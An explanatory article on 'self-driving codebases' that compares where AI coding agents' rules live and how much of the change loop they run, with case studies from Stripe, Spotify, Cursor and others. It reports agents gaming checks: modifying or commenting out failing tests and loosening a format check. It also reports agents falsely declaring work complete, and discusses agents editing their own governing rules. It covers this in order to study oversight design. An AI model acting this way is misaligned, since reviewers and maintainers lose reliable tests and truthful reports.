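# Self-Driving Codebases: Software That Holds the Means of Its Own Development, and How to Oversee It

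## How software is changed, and what "self-driving" has come to mean

A self-driving codebase is software that AI agents extend and repair with little human help on each change. A codebase, which programmers also call a repository, is the set of files that make up a program, along with its tests, documentation and settings. Version control software keeps every earlier version of those files, so a team can see who changed what and restore an earlier version. For decades people made nearly all changes by hand. In 2026 AI agents write much of the code at many software companies, and in a few projects they also choose what to work on and merge the result.

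"Self-driving" has no settled definition, and the companies that use the term most have products to sell. It covers two different designs. In the more common one, a tool outside the codebase starts the agents, instructs them and handles their output. In the other, the instructions, the tests and the rules for accepting changes are files in the codebase, which an agent can read and sometimes rewrite.

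### One bug, from complaint to release

Readbetter is a small program that converts email newsletters into e-books for Amazon's Kindle. Its developer, Robert Bouschery, recounts in *Self-Driving Codebases* that Amazon occasionally rejects a file and sends only a vague email notice that it could not be processed. Suppose Amazon rejects a file because the newsletter's title contains a raw ampersand, which the e-book format does not accept.

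Bouschery used to handle such a rejection by tracing the affected account, downloading the file, running validation scripts on it, finding and fixing the responsible code, testing the fix and shipping a new release. In a company, support staff sort the complaint, a manager turns it into a ticket, and a developer picks it up some days later.

The developer works on a branch, a separate line of work that doesn't affect the main version. Each saved step is a commit, a record of which lines changed, who changed them and when. One commit might add the line that converts the ampersand, and another might add a test that feeds the program a newsletter called "Salt & Pepper" and checks that it produces a valid file. The developer then opens a pull request, a proposal to add these commits to the main version, and colleagues can read the changed lines and object to them.

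The pull request also triggers continuous integration (CI), a service that rebuilds the program and runs its tests on every proposed change. Teams often require passing tests and a second person's approval before a change joins the main version. Any such required check or approval is called a merge gate. After the merge, the team releases the new version to users. If it breaks something else, the team can perform a rollback, which restores an earlier accepted version. A rollback cannot undo what the program has already done, so a garbled e-book that reached a customer's Kindle stays there.

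The change loop is the sequence of noticing a need, choosing the work, writing the change, checking it, accepting it, and releasing it. Scripts took over parts of the checking and releasing long ago. Coding agents can now take on the remaining steps.

### Three ways to hand the bug to an agent

A coding agent is a large language model that runs in a loop with tools. *The End of Code Review* (2026) defines it as a model that can read and write files, execute commands, run tests and look up documentation, and that repeats these actions until it reaches its goal or a stopping condition. To fix the ampersand bug, an agent would run the validator on the rejected file, get an error that points to the title, search for the code that writes titles, edit it and run the validator again. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a failed first repair is still useful as evidence for the next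 attempt.

The program around the model is called the harness. It gives the model context and tools and determines what happens to the output. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* surveys harnesses that include AutoCodeRover, which provides a structured search of the code, and Debug2Fix, which connects the model to a debugger so that it can observe the program as it runs. Because harnesses differ, the same model may fix a bug in one and fail in another. For example, an agent without access to the rejected file could only guess that the ampersand was the problem.

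In the simplest arrangement, a person asks for the fix. Bouschery reads Amazon's email, opens the project, describes the problem to an agent, reads the proposed edit and either accepts it or asks for another try. Truell, a co-founder of Cursor, which makes an AI code editor and agents that run in the cloud, calls this the second era of AI-assisted coding in *The third era of AI software development*. The first was autocomplete, in which the tool finished the line a programmer was typing. In the second era, the developer is still involved at every step, which limits how many agents one developer can direct at once. The change loop here consists mostly of the developer's habits, so rejected files pile up if Bouschery goes on holiday.

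An outside service can remove that dependence. Cursor's *The next level of autonomy*, a product page, offers agents that start on a schedule, such as every hour, or in response to an event, such as a post in a bug-reports channel. The customer types the instructions into Cursor's service, which also has a memory tool for lessons from past runs. A rejected e-book could then lead to a pull request before anyone at the company has read the email.

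Bouschery built what he or she calls the "lite version" of a self-driving codebase. Readbetter already parsed incoming email, so Bouschery added a function that recognises Amazon's failure notice, extracts the relevant details and starts a Cursor agent on an isolated cloud machine. The agent investigates, writes a fix and opens a pull request. Bouschery notes that the trigger can be part of the product, as it is here, or sit in a separate automation tool.

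The rest of the process can move into the repository too. One file might list the events that start an agent, another might hold the instructions for investigating a rejected e-book, and a third might set which tests a change must pass and whether a person has to approve it. The repository may even contain the harness. An agent that repairs the ampersand bug can then propose changes to the process as well as the program. It might add a line about special characters to the instructions, which every later agent would start with. It might also loosen the format check so that the bad file passes.

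Developers already report both kinds of edit. *The Kitchen Loop* (Roy, 2026) describes an automated loop that finds faults in a product, files tickets, and writes, tests and merges the fixes. The loop also updates its own instruction files. Roy warns that language models often cheat to pass a test, sometimes by modifying the test. Much therefore depends on the codebase around the agent. In CNCF's *When AI agents become contributors* (2026), a developer of KubeStellar Console writes of being surprised less by the model's abilities than by the "heavy lifting" that the surrounding codebase had to do.

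Governing files are the files that determine how agents make changes and how those changes are accepted. Development is *built-in* when the rules and machinery of the change loop are versioned parts of the codebase, and *outside-driven* when a tool outside the codebase defines and runs the loop. Many projects mix the two. For example, Readbetter's trigger is in its own code, but the agent that responds to it belongs to Cursor.

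### Where the phrase comes from

The comparison between software development and driving is older than the phrase "self-driving codebase". At a summit organised by AI Engineer (2023), a speaker sorted AI coding tools into six levels, from no assistance to full autonomy. At level 0 the developer does everything, like a driver who steers, accelerates and brakes unaided.

Cursor popularized the term "self-driving codebases" in February 2026. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* described a swarm of agents that ran for a week and made most of the commits to an experimental web browser. Lin used the phrase only in the title and did not define it. Later that month, two colleagues, Nelle and Robbins, used it more broadly in *Cursor agents can now control their own computers*. Their goal was codebases in which "agents merge PRs, manage rollouts, and monitor production" (PRs are pull requests, and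 a rollout is the staged release of a new version). They had live products in mind, whereas Lin's browser was never meant for outside users and so had no production to monitor. Cursor had not yet reached that goal. At the time, cloud agents created somewhat more than 30% of the pull requests it merged, and developers still decided what shipped.

Ona, a company that provides cloud environments for agents, took up the phrase on 24 February 2026 with *The Self-Driving Codebase*, a website that Ona's *Launching background-agents.com* (2026) describes as a visual guide to such codebases. Despite its title, the guide is about "background agents", which run in the cloud and start on an event, a schedule or a system signal, without a developer at the keyboard. It distinguishes them from CI because CI executes predefined steps, whereas a background agent works out what the problem is and writes code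 for it.

A month later the company made a stronger claim. Ona's *How Stripe and Ramp Built Self-Driving Codebases* (2026) describes software that agents write, review, test and deploy continuously, and states that Stripe, Ramp and Spotify "have already built it". As evidence, it reports that Stripe's system merges over 1,300 agent-generated pull requests a week. That figure shows how much agents write at Stripe but not who approves the changes, and Ona's own guide lists human review of pull requests among the controls that keep background agents safe.

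By September the tone was less optimistic. In *Towards Self-Driving Codebases*, written for the developer-tools company Detail, Robinson (2026) asks how a much larger share of the work could get done without engineers' attention, and concedes that people still drive "basically all" real software work. Many companies set large numbers of agents to work in the first half of the year, and Robinson calls the results "pretty disappointing". For Robinson, a codebase drives itself to the extent that engineers can stop thinking about it. Agents would catch most bugs, trace errors in production and keep the design of the screens consistent, and people would supply the ideas. This definition does not depend on where the agents' instructions are kept.

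Other writers use "self-driving" in still other senses. Razgaitis (2026), in *Towards Self-Driving Codebases*, uses it for a pair of agents set against each other to produce "self-healing" code. Traversal's *Introducing Self-Driving Production* applies it to the running system rather than the code, though an engineer still reviews each fix. Masad (2026), in *The Rise of the Self-Driving Company*, applies it to whole firms. Others prefer different terms: Roy uses "self-evolving codebase", and LeadDev's *The autonomous codebase* (2026) describes an autonomous or self-maintaining codebase as a future development.

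Most of these writers work for companies that stand to gain if the idea catches on. Lin closes by saying that the findings will inform Cursor's product. SpaceX has since bought Cursor for $60 billion, in a deal that closed in August 2026 (Moon, 2026, *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor*), and Cursor now displays the sentence about merging, rollouts and monitoring as a slogan. Ona became part of OpenAI on 10 August (Landgraf, *Ona is joining OpenAI*). These commercial interests are a reason to read "self-driving" as an ambition until a company shows which steps of the change loop people no longer take part in. They don't make the engineering reports false, and Lin is frank about designs that failed.

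The metaphor fits errors poorly. A car that strays a little in its lane can correct itself by steering back. The developer tonyh2021 (2026) argues in *AI Code Is Self-Driving?* that a small mistake in software stays, and that other code and tests grow around it until it constrains every later change. Roy cites a 2025 study by He and colleagues that fits this argument. After developers adopted Cursor, their gain in speed had faded by the third month, but a 42% rise in the complexity of the code persisted. Lin's experience is mixed. Small errors in the browser project appeared and got fixed at a steady rate, but an early version settled on an architecture that could not grow into a full browser, which Lin blames on the original instructions.

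### Older self-managing systems

The idea of software that maintains itself is more than twenty years old. *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (Kephart and Chess, 2003) describes IBM's plan for computer systems that would manage themselves according to high-level objectives set by administrators. In its main example, an accounting system installs five new modules, finds faulty output in three of them within minutes, reverts to its old version, identifies the module responsible and sends a ticket to a developer, who debugs it. Software performs every step except writing the fix. Traditional self-adaptive systems had a similar limit, since they rearrange components they already have, according to *Software Self-Extension with SelfEvolve* (Fahim, Adebayo and Ferrari, 2026). Fahim and colleagues built a prototype that uses a language model to write a missing function while the program is running,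 and it succeeded in 51 of 55 runs on eleven small problems that they had devised. Dependency updaters such as Dependabot and Renovate, which many projects adopted before coding agents existed, do change the codebase, but by fixed rules. They check for newer versions of outside libraries and open pull requests that raise the version numbers, usually following a settings file in the repository. Coding agents now raise a choice that Kephart and Chess foresaw, which is whether to keep the manager separate from what it manages. They drew the two as distinct parts of each self-managing element, but expected that the line between them might "melt away" eventually.

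When AI agents change a program, is the process that directs them part of a tool outside the codebase, or is it written in files inside the codebase that the agents can read and perhaps rewrite? How does this affect the people who must review the agents' changes, take responsibility for them and be able to stop them?

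## How to tell whether a codebase drives itself or is driven by a tool

How much of the change loop runs without a person (autonomy) is a separate question from whether development is built into the codebase or driven from outside (location). Writing about self-driving codebases often confuses the two. Cai, Zhang and Ren (2025), in *AI-Driven Self-Evolving Software*, ask whether AI can become "a core component of software" so that software evolves without human involvement, as though building the AI in would make the software autonomous. Their prototype contains the agents that write and test its new code, but this did not make it autonomous, because in all four case studies the agents wrote nothing until a user asked for something, such as a weather forecast or an expense recorder.

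### High autonomy outside the codebase, low autonomy inside it

Cursor's browser project was highly autonomous, but very little of the software that drove it was in the browser's own codebase. In January, Fortune (2026) described the project as an experiment with hundreds of agents acting as planners, workers and judges. According to Lin, nobody intervened during the week-long run, and the agents' output peaked at about 1,000 commits an hour. The harness that ran the agents had its own repository, so a copy of the browser's code would not include it. It ran on a single large Linux machine that the researchers operated from a terminal, and they rewrote the agents' instructions between runs.

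GitHub, the code-hosting company, offers nearly the reverse. Its Agentic Workflows, in public preview since June 2026, let a team write an agent's instructions in a text file in the repository. A header in the file sets what starts the agent and what it may do. A command compiles the file into a lock file that GitHub Actions, the company's service for automated jobs, can run. GitHub tells teams to commit both files, so a copy of the repository includes the rules. The agent has little freedom, however. It runs with read-only permissions by default (GitHub, 2026), and GitHub recommends that it change code by proposing a pull request for a person to review. The pull request starts as a draft, and the agent cannot override that setting.

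This restraint is a choice, and a team could loosen it while keeping the workflow in the same two files. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* lists an experimental option that merges pull requests once they pass certain policy checks. Turning it on would make the workflow more autonomous.

Giving coding agents more autonomy can mean adding software outside the codebase. *The AI Codebase Maturity Model* (Anderson, 2026) describes how Anderson used coding agents to build KubeStellar Console, a dashboard for managing clusters of servers. At first the agents proposed changes and people approved them. When Anderson let the agents merge without approval, a separate program called Hive, with its own repository, took over waking, restarting and coordinating them. The agents' own scheduling features had kept failing silently, and Anderson preferred to rely on ordinary Linux tools.

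### A procedure for locating the machinery

There is no established test of location. The procedure below is a proposal, worked out on six cases and untried on others.

For each step of the change loop, from noticing a need to releasing the change, ask:

- Which file, service or person holds the rule?
- Who can change the rule? The possible answers include the agent, the project's maintainers and an outside vendor.
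- Does version control record the rule together with the code?

These answers can differ. An agent can read but not change a rule in the repository that only an administrator can edit. An agent that stores a lesson in a vendor's memory tool changes how later agents behave without leaving a commit that anyone could inspect or undo.

Two thought experiments then check the answers. In the first, the reader imagines replacing the model with one from another company and asks which rules would still apply. In the second, the reader imagines that the company supplying the agent or its harness has shut down, taking its tool with it, and asks what would be left. Whatever still works is built into the codebase. Since no file acts by itself, the team may supply an ordinary substitute, such as another machine to run the tests on, but it may not reconstruct rules that only the vendor had.

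Readbetter, the newsletter converter, drives itself at some steps and is driven by a tool at others. Its function for detecting a rejected e-book is built in and would work as before if Cursor's agent ran on a different model. If Cursor shut down, the function would still recognise Amazon's notice, but its call for an agent would fail and Bouschery would have to find the fault by hand.

Some teams have prepared for such a change of tool. RAS Commander's *Multi-Harness Agent Contract* (2026) describes how one project supports both Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex in the same repository. One set of files holds the instructions that both agents share, and others hold roles, skills and notes in the form each tool expects. If the project dropped Claude Code, Codex could still use the shared instructions, but someone would have to translate the Claude-specific roles before it could use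 them.

*User-Guided Evolution* (Dong, Tinnes and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to this procedure. It compares eight ways of changing software by who searches for a solution, what constrains the change, who selects the result and where the result ends up. It also shows why "who can change it" needs a separate answer. In its proposed design, a user and a coding agent can rewrite an application's source code, but only within limits set by the application's owner. In a trial on an email program, the system rejected all 15 hostile or infeasible requests. The comparison does not cover whether the limits are versioned with the code or what would remain after a change of supplier.

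### Six cases

The cases in the table range from GitHub's Dependabot, which updates dependencies, to the last case, Ouroboros, a coding agent that edits its own program. The table also includes Cursor's browser, the GitHub workflow, KubeStellar Console and an internal OpenAI product. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) reports that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, wrote every line of that product. *Ouroboros* (Razzhigaev, Gritsaev and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Ouroboros repository contains most of the agent's harness.

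| Case | Where the rules are | Who can change them | Who merges | Replace the model | Remove the vendor's tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependabot | Schedule and scope in a versioned file; the rest in GitHub's service | Maintainers; GitHub for its service | A person | It has no model | The settings remain, but no updates arrive |
| Cursor's browser | In a separate harness and the researchers' instructions | The researchers | Agents | The harness still works | The browser's code remains, without its change loop |
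| GitHub agentic workflow | In two versioned files, plus some GitHub settings | Maintainers; by default GitHub refuses the agent's edits | A person, unless the team allows automatic merging | Works after a change of setting and login details | The instructions remain readable; the triggers and safeguards stop |
| OpenAI's product | In versioned documents, plans, tests and CI settings; engineers' prompts are outside | Agents, under engineers' direction | Often agents; human review is optional | The rules still apply, though the team shaped them for Codex | The rules and checks remain, and another agent could use them |
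| KubeStellar Console | In versioned instructions, tests and workflows; Hive is outside | The maintainer; automated jobs for some settings | People at first, agents later | "Modest effort", according to Anderson | Without Hive, the rules and tests remain but the agents lose their coordinator |
| Ouroboros | Mostly in its own repository; launcher, spending limit and stop command are outside | The agent, within a mode that the owner selects | The agent, after review by other models | Works; its developers have used several | It has no vendor's harness, but still needs a model |

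Dependabot puts only a few rules in the codebase. GitHub's *About Dependabot version updates* says that a team switches it on by committing a settings file, and *Enabling Dependabot version updates* explains how that file sets which folders to watch and how often. GitHub's service does the rest, up to the pull request, which GitHub leaves a person to check and merge. Under this procedure the settings file counts as built in, but it would have no effect without the service, and counting versioned files alone would miss that dependence.

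The GitHub workflow is easier to move to another model than to another host. A team can choose among engines including GitHub's Copilot, Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini, but every run needs GitHub Actions. Without GitHub, another agent could still follow the instructions, but the lock file would not run. The agent also cannot normally edit the rules it works under. GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)* says that the service by default refuses an agent's changes to the repository's instruction files, its lists of outside libraries and the folder that holds the workflows.

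OpenAI's team put far more of its process into the repository because, as Lopopolo writes, anything the agent can't access while running "effectively doesn't exist" for it. The team moved decisions out of chat threads and people's heads into versioned files, and Codex wrote programs that check whether the code follows the team's rules. Those files and programs would remain if OpenAI withdrew Codex. The engineers' prompts and Codex's harness are outside the repository. In August 2026, however, OpenAI presented the harness as an open platform, and *From Software Engineering to Harness Engineering* (Huang, 2026) studied its public source code. The team could therefore keep a copy of the harness running, but it would be built in only if the project stored that copy alongside its own code.

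The word "harness" is ambiguous. Lin uses it for the program around the agents. In Lopopolo's title it seems to cover the documents, checks and tests that the team built for Codex. *Harness Engineering*, a commentary on Martin Fowler's website, notes that Lopopolo's article uses the word only once in its text and suggests that the term may have been an afterthought. A company that claims to own its harness could mean either.

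The model test shows whether a codebase's rules carry over to a new model, but it takes a trial to find out whether the quality of the work does too. KubeStellar Console illustrates this limit. Anderson calls the AI model a "commodity component" and expects that rebuilding the surrounding tests and instructions would take months. Hive can switch an agent from one vendor's tool to another while the system is running. But between January and April 2026 the project merged only 37% of the pull requests from GitHub's Copilot, against 86% of pull requests overall. Copilot may have had harder or vaguer tasks, so the gap doesn't prove that it was a worse agent, but it does make it hard to treat agents as interchangeable. The Decoder reports that Cursor also found differences between models, with GPT-5.2 planning better than GPT-5.1-Codex even though OpenAI trained the latter specifically for coding.

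Ouroboros has the most of its development process built in, since its repository holds the task loop, the prompts, the tools and the logic for reviewing changes. Its developers, Razzhigaev and colleagues, compare it with six other systems by what each can change about itself, and it is the only one with full marks in every column of their table. Live-SWE-agent can write new prompts and tools but can't alter its core program. The Darwin Gödel Machine can alter its core program, but benchmark scores rather than reviews decide which changes it keeps. Ouroboros's developers deliberately left the launcher, the spending limit and the stop command outside the part that the agent can edit. The owner also selects a mode that blocks the agent's edits to its own repository, allows only ordinary ones, or opens the protected files to changes that pass review.

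### Scales of autonomy

Most published scales rank projects by how little of the work people do. They are modelled on the levels of driving automation, which NHTSA, the US road safety agency, sets out in *Levels of Automation*. At Level 3 the car drives, but a person must be ready to take over. At Level 5 it drives everywhere and needs no driver. The levels don't depend on whether the driving software runs in the car or in a distant data centre.

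Dan Shapiro applied this idea to programming in January 2026, with a scale of six levels numbered from zero. *The Five Levels* (Willison, 2026) quotes Shapiro as having seen "dozens of companies" pass through the same levels. At Level 0 the AI is "spicy autocomplete". At Level 1 it is like an intern who writes unimportant pieces, and at Level 2 it is like a junior developer whose every line a person still reviews. At Level 3 the AI writes most of the code and the person reviews it full-time. At Level 4 the person works on specifications and plans, as a manager would. Level 5 is the "dark factory", named after robot factories that need no lights. Willison had met one team that worked this way, and none of its members read the code.

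An older scale comes from All Hands AI, the company behind the coding agent OpenDevin. Neubig, in *Levels of Autonomy in AI-enhanced Software Engineering*, also counts from zero:

- Level 0: the developer has no help from AI.
- Level 1: the AI completes code as the developer types.
- Level 2: it also edits existing code.
- Level 3: it handles whole tasks of particular kinds, such as writing tests or documentation.
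- Level 4: it can do every kind of development task, under close supervision.
- Level 5: it works largely independently in all conditions.

KubeStellar's agents were merging their own fixes by April 2026. Neubig's earlier remark that he knew of no system that had reached Level 5, or even aspired to it, is therefore out of date.

Neither scale measures whether a project's rules are in its own repository. Agents did nearly all the work on both Cursor's browser and OpenAI's product, but the browser's rules were in an outside harness and the product's were mostly in its repository. A company could also move up either scale by giving an outside tool permission to merge, without adding any rules or tests to its codebase.

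### A scale based on what the codebase holds

Anderson objects that such scales measure "human absence" and reward teams for giving AI freedom before they can tell how well it performs. The AI Codebase Maturity Model instead ranks a codebase by its feedback mechanisms, which record how agents perform and influence what they do next. Its form comes from the Capability Maturity Model, a 1993 scheme for grading how organisations develop software.

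| Level | What the codebase has | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Assisted | The program itself, with no stored guidance for agents | Start every exchange and review all output |
| 2. Instructed | Files that record preferences, conventions and design decisions | Write the rules |
| 3. Measured | Reliable tests, and records of how many AI changes the project accepts | Interpret the numbers |
| 4. Adaptive | Settings that change automatically when the numbers cross a threshold | Oversee the automation |
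| 5. Semi-automated | Enough rules and tests for agents to find problems and propose fixes unprompted | Approve or reject the proposals |
| 6. Fully autonomous | Policies for a group of agents, rules for automatic merging, and rollback procedures | Set direction and audit afterwards |

At Level 4, for example, KubeStellar Console stopped generating work in any category where the project had accepted fewer than 20% of the AI's pull requests.

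At its lower levels, Anderson's model comes much closer to measuring whether the means of development are in the codebase. A reader can open the repository and look for the instruction files, the tests and the acceptance records. At the top, the model goes back to measuring human absence. Anderson writes that at Level 5 the system proposes and "at L6, it acts", so the two levels differ in who approves. The model also defines Level 6 feedback as relying on "external orchestration", which at KubeStellar meant Hive. A project can therefore reach the highest level by adding a tool that is not part of its codebase.

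AI-MM SET, one of the rival scales in Anderson's comparison, scores autonomy, controls and governance separately, so its scores would show when a team has high autonomy but weak controls. None of the scales in the comparison treats location as a separate dimension.

The model's strongest claim, that "you cannot skip levels", is only partly supported. Some of the steps do depend on one another. For example, a project can't adjust its settings to match acceptance rates that it never recorded. But a few such dependencies don't establish a single order for all six levels. Many older projects had thorough tests long before anybody wrote an instruction file for an AI agent, so they had part of Level 3 without Level 2.

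The evidence for the claim is one project with one main maintainer, who used it for about four months, including roughly a week at Level 6. Anderson acknowledges these limits and that the account leaves out projects that got stuck. Also, because the project passed through every level in order, we can't tell what would have happened had it missed one. The project merged 16 pull requests a day in January and 81 in April, and Anderson attributes the rise to the feedback mechanisms, since the model stayed the same. But Hive also began running several agents in parallel in April, which would probably produce more pull requests whatever level the codebase had reached. The counts also don't measure whether the changes were worth making.

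OpenAI's product doesn't fit the sequence well, because Codex generated the product's CI settings and instruction file together at the start, before there was any code to maintain. Cursor's researchers removed the judge that assessed finished work and the central check on changes before they were merged into the main version, then let agents run for a week. This shows that a project can have great autonomy without following the sequence, but not that doing so is safe for software with outside users.

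The history of self-driving cars is another reason for caution. Safe Autonomy, a blog on vehicle safety, points out that the numbered driving levels "were never intended to be a deployment path", but 4brad's *NHTSA/SAE's "levels" of robocars may be contributing to highway deaths* complains that the numbering made people expect companies to build them in order. Google's team instead gave up on a highway car that a person would occasionally drive and turned to a taxi for a limited area, according to the version of the article on Robohub.

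### What is left of the distinction

The differences in the table hold even though every codebase needs an outside model and computers to run on, which could be taken to mean that none really drives itself. Ordinary programs also depend on outside operating systems and compilers, and their developers still determine what the programs do. Dependence on a model is a stronger objection, because a model makes judgements that no file spells out. Razzhigaev and colleagues warn that switching models can alter what an agent refuses to do, expose it to new kinds of manipulation and change its costs by orders of magnitude, all while the task looks the same to the user, so they treat a change of model as something to audit. A repository can record which model to use, but if a supplier only rents out access to that model and then updates it, every step that relies on it may change without a commit. Hive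 can also run models on a team's own machines, which gives the team control over such updates.

Files do nothing until a program runs them, and that program may enforce a file's rules strictly, loosely or not at all. An instruction file works only as far as the model follows it. Lopopolo's team turned some written rules into automatic checks when the documentation fell short. GitHub lets a team require a named person's approval before a workflow makes any changes. The team picks the reviewers on a settings page outside the repository's files, and GitHub's infrastructure enforces the requirement, so the agent can't get around it by editing the workflow. For each rule, an assessor should also ask what enforces it and whether the agent could change that enforcement.

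A sceptic could fairly call some of these "autonomous" systems merely automated. Hive, for example, counts the waiting tasks every five minutes and uses fixed thresholds to pick one of four work rates, much as a thermostat would. An agent that investigates an unfamiliar fault and decides how to repair it is doing something nobody wrote down in advance. GitHub makes the same distinction when it recommends ordinary scripts for builds and tests, and agents for work that needs interpretation. But this distinction doesn't determine where a system is located, since a simple script can be built into the codebase and a sophisticated agent can belong entirely to a vendor.

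The distinction between driving itself and being driven by a tool applies to parts of a codebase's change loop, and seldom to the whole codebase. It matters most when a rule changes. Suppose an agent is trying to get the newsletter with the ampersand past Readbetter's format check. If the check is a file in the repository that the agent may edit, the agent can propose a looser version. The edit then appears in the pull request, where a reviewer can catch it, and a rollback can restore the old check. If the check belongs to an outside service, the agent may be unable to change it, but the vendor could loosen it for every customer at once, and the repository's history would not record the change. The overseer has to protect a built-in check from the agent, but for an outside check needs disclosure of changes from the vendor and a way to stop using the service if those changes are unacceptable.

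## Driving a codebase from outside: agent fleets and background agents

At the payments company Stripe, an engineer can start a coding agent from a Slack conversation about a bug and do nothing more until the agent has a change to show. Stripe calls these agents minions. They are an example of outside-driven development, because the system that starts them and handles their output serves the whole company and isn't part of the programs they work on. Stripe's *Minions*, a two-part article, describes a run step by step:

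1. An engineer tags the minions app in Slack or presses a button on a ticket. Stripe's CI creates some of these tickets itself, for example when it detects a test that passes and fails at random.
2. The system assigns the minion a "devbox", a cloud machine that already has a recent copy of Stripe's code. The machine can't reach live services, customer data or the open internet, so any mistake stays on it.
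3. The system follows the links in the Slack conversation and gives the minion the tickets and documents it finds.
4. The minion writes the change. Ordinary scripts handle the steps that need no judgement, such as running style checks and uploading the code.
5. CI selects relevant tests from a collection of more than three million. If any fail and have no automatic repair, the minion gets one more attempt. After a second failure, the work goes back to the engineer.
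6. The engineer reads the result and either sends the minion further instructions or opens the pull request and asks a colleague to review it.

Stripe allows minions only two rounds of CI because each round takes time and money, and the company expects further attempts to help less and less. In February 2026, Stripe was merging at least 1,300 minion-written pull requests a week, and people reviewed all of them. Stripe's code handles more than $1 trillion in payments a year. Minions work unattended, but one person still requests each change and another approves it.

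### The same change in a thousand places

Spotify uses its agent, Honk, mainly for migrations, in which many programs need the same kind of change. The company already had a system called Fleet Management that ran a script on every affected repository and opened a pull request in each. Scripts worked well for simple edits but poorly for unusual cases. According to Spotify's *1,500+ PRs Later*, the script that updates Java libraries grew to over 20,000 lines. In 2025 Spotify began letting engineers replace the script with written instructions to an agent. The rest of Fleet Management, from choosing repositories to merging, stayed the same.

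Two Spotify engineers said in a talk covered by InfoQ's *QCon London 2026* (2026) that the agents had taken shortcuts to get a program to build, such as commenting out failing tests or switching to an older version of Java. Spotify worried most about changes that pass every test but still do the wrong thing, since reviewers can easily miss them among thousands of similar ones. Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* (2025) describes two defences. The first is a set of "verifiers" that format, build and test the code. The agent can run them but can't see how they work. The second is a language model that compares each finished change with the original instructions. It rejected about a quarter of the agent's sessions, most often because the agent had done more than the instructions asked. The agent then corrected itself in half of the rejected sessions.

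By March 2026 Spotify had removed the judge. Its engineers said the judge had blocked valid changes and that, with better models, putting verification steps in the prompt was enough. It is hard to tell how much protection Spotify gave up, because it had not formally evaluated the judge when it published the rejection rate, and nobody outside the company knows how many of those rejections were right.

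Honk took three months to reach 1,000 merged pull requests in 2025, and by March 2026 it was merging that many every ten days. Spotify's engineers said that review had become the bottleneck. Spotify now lets the engineer in charge of a migration approve the migration's pull requests, and it is considering merging documentation changes automatically. Ona names Spotify among companies that have humans review all agent output, but an engineer who approves changes from their own migration is not an independent reviewer.

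Spotify's *Coding Is No Longer the Constraint* reports that Fleet Management has merged more than 2.5 million automated pull requests, most of them with no human involved. That total covers several years and includes changes made by ordinary scripts, so it does not show how many AI-written changes were merged without anyone reading them.

One person can now start a great deal of work this way. *Shipping 100+ PRs to production in a week* (2026) describes how its author merged 170 pull requests in seven days in November. Of these, 153 came from an internal cloud harness at the company Imprint, and the other 17, which needed more care over detail and user experience, came from a harness on the author's laptop.

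### Cursor's browser experiment

Lin's experiment at Cursor went further, since nobody reviewed or approved changes during a run. The aim was to develop a harness for large numbers of agents, and the test task was to build a browser, FastRender. Lin told Willison (2026, *Wilson Lin on FastRender*) that a browser suited the test because it is huge, public standards specify it in detail, and anyone can see on the screen how well it works.

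Lin began with one agent. It wrote a plan, and Lin kept telling it to "keep going", but it lost track of the work and reported success far too early. Running several agents in parallel was faster but not much better, because they couldn't communicate.

The next design gave the agents a shared file where each could see what the others were doing and claim a task. An agent had to lock the file before changing it, so that two agents could not write to it at once. Agents held the lock too long or failed to release it, and Lin found that 20 agents slowed to the speed of one to three. A version without locks reduced the waiting, but no agent was responsible for the whole browser, so the agents made small, safe changes and avoided the hard problems.

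Lin then divided the work into roles. A planner decided what to do, an executor was responsible for getting it done and assigned tasks to workers, and a judge decided after each round whether to run another. This solved many of the coordination problems, but each round took as long as its slowest worker, and the plan couldn't change when agents discovered something new. So Lin merged the planner into the executor and dropped the judge. The new executor had to plan, explore, assign tasks, review and merge code, and decide when the work was finished. It started to pause at random, stop other agents, do their work itself and declare the job complete when it wasn't. Lin concluded that it had too many roles at once.

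In the final design, a root planner is responsible for the whole goal and writes no code. It can hand part of the goal to a subplanner, which can create subplanners of its own. Each worker takes one task and completes it in its own copy of the repository, without contact with other workers. It then writes a "handoff" that describes what it did and any doubts, discoveries or departures from the task. The system passes this to the planner that requested the work, so planners can adjust their plans without hundreds of agents having to communicate with one another. Lin showed Willison a run devoted to CSS, the language that controls how web pages look. After almost 46 hours, its 9 planners had 232 tasks finished and 111 under way.

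One large machine could run about 300 agents. Cursor split the work on the browser into several streams, each with its own harness and machine, and ran up to about 2,000 agents at once. During the week-long run, the agents made about 10 million tool calls, such as reading a file or running a command.

To reach that speed, Lin gave up two kinds of control. An earlier version had an "integrator", an agent that checked all finished work and resolved conflicts before merging it. Hundreds of workers had to wait for it, so Lin removed it and let workers merge their own changes. Lin also stopped requiring every commit to be free of errors. Under that rule, one typo could halt the whole system while many agents abandoned their tasks to fix it and got in each other's way. Without it, most agents could keep working while others fixed the small, steady stream of errors. Lin suggests that before a release,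 an agent should take a snapshot of the code and clean it up on a separate branch.

### What outsiders found in the browser

Cursor announced the browser on 14 January 2026 and published its code. Two days later, the developer embedding-shapes (2026) reported in *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* that the code would not compile (turn into a runnable program). It produced 34 errors, and none of the latest 100 commits compiled cleanly. At the swarm's peak rate of about 1,000 commits an hour, 100 commits take six minutes, so these failures don't refute Lin's account of errors that appear and soon disappear. But outsiders could not run the browser Cursor had published, and a cleaned-up snapshot of the kind Lin later suggested would have prevented that.

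Lin replied on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, that the harness sometimes leaves the code incomplete but does converge. Lin also added a newer version that fixed the build. By 19 January the browser ran. In Willison's trial of it, described in *12 posts tagged “cursor”*, pages were legible and mostly correct, though a huge plus sign appeared near Google's search button.

The browser's structure was a more serious problem. Software Improvement Group, a company that sells code analysis, rated it 1.3 out of 5 for maintainability, in the bottom 5% of the systems it sees. In *We analyzed the code of Cursor's AI-built browser FastRender* (2026), the company estimates that changing FastRender would take about four times as long as making a similar change to a well-built system. The code's architecture scored 2.1 out of 5 because its parts depend too heavily on one another. Gregory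 Terzian, who helps maintain the open-source browser engine Servo, called the code "a tangle of spaghetti", according to Buntz's *Cursor is using AI to build the next Cursor* (2026).

Software Improvement Group also estimated that the code would have taken 110 years of human work, which probably overstates what the agents wrote. The firm counted over 3 million lines, and Buntz notes that a count of that size includes other people's libraries, test files and the agents' own notes. Cursor first announced that the agents had written over 1 million lines.

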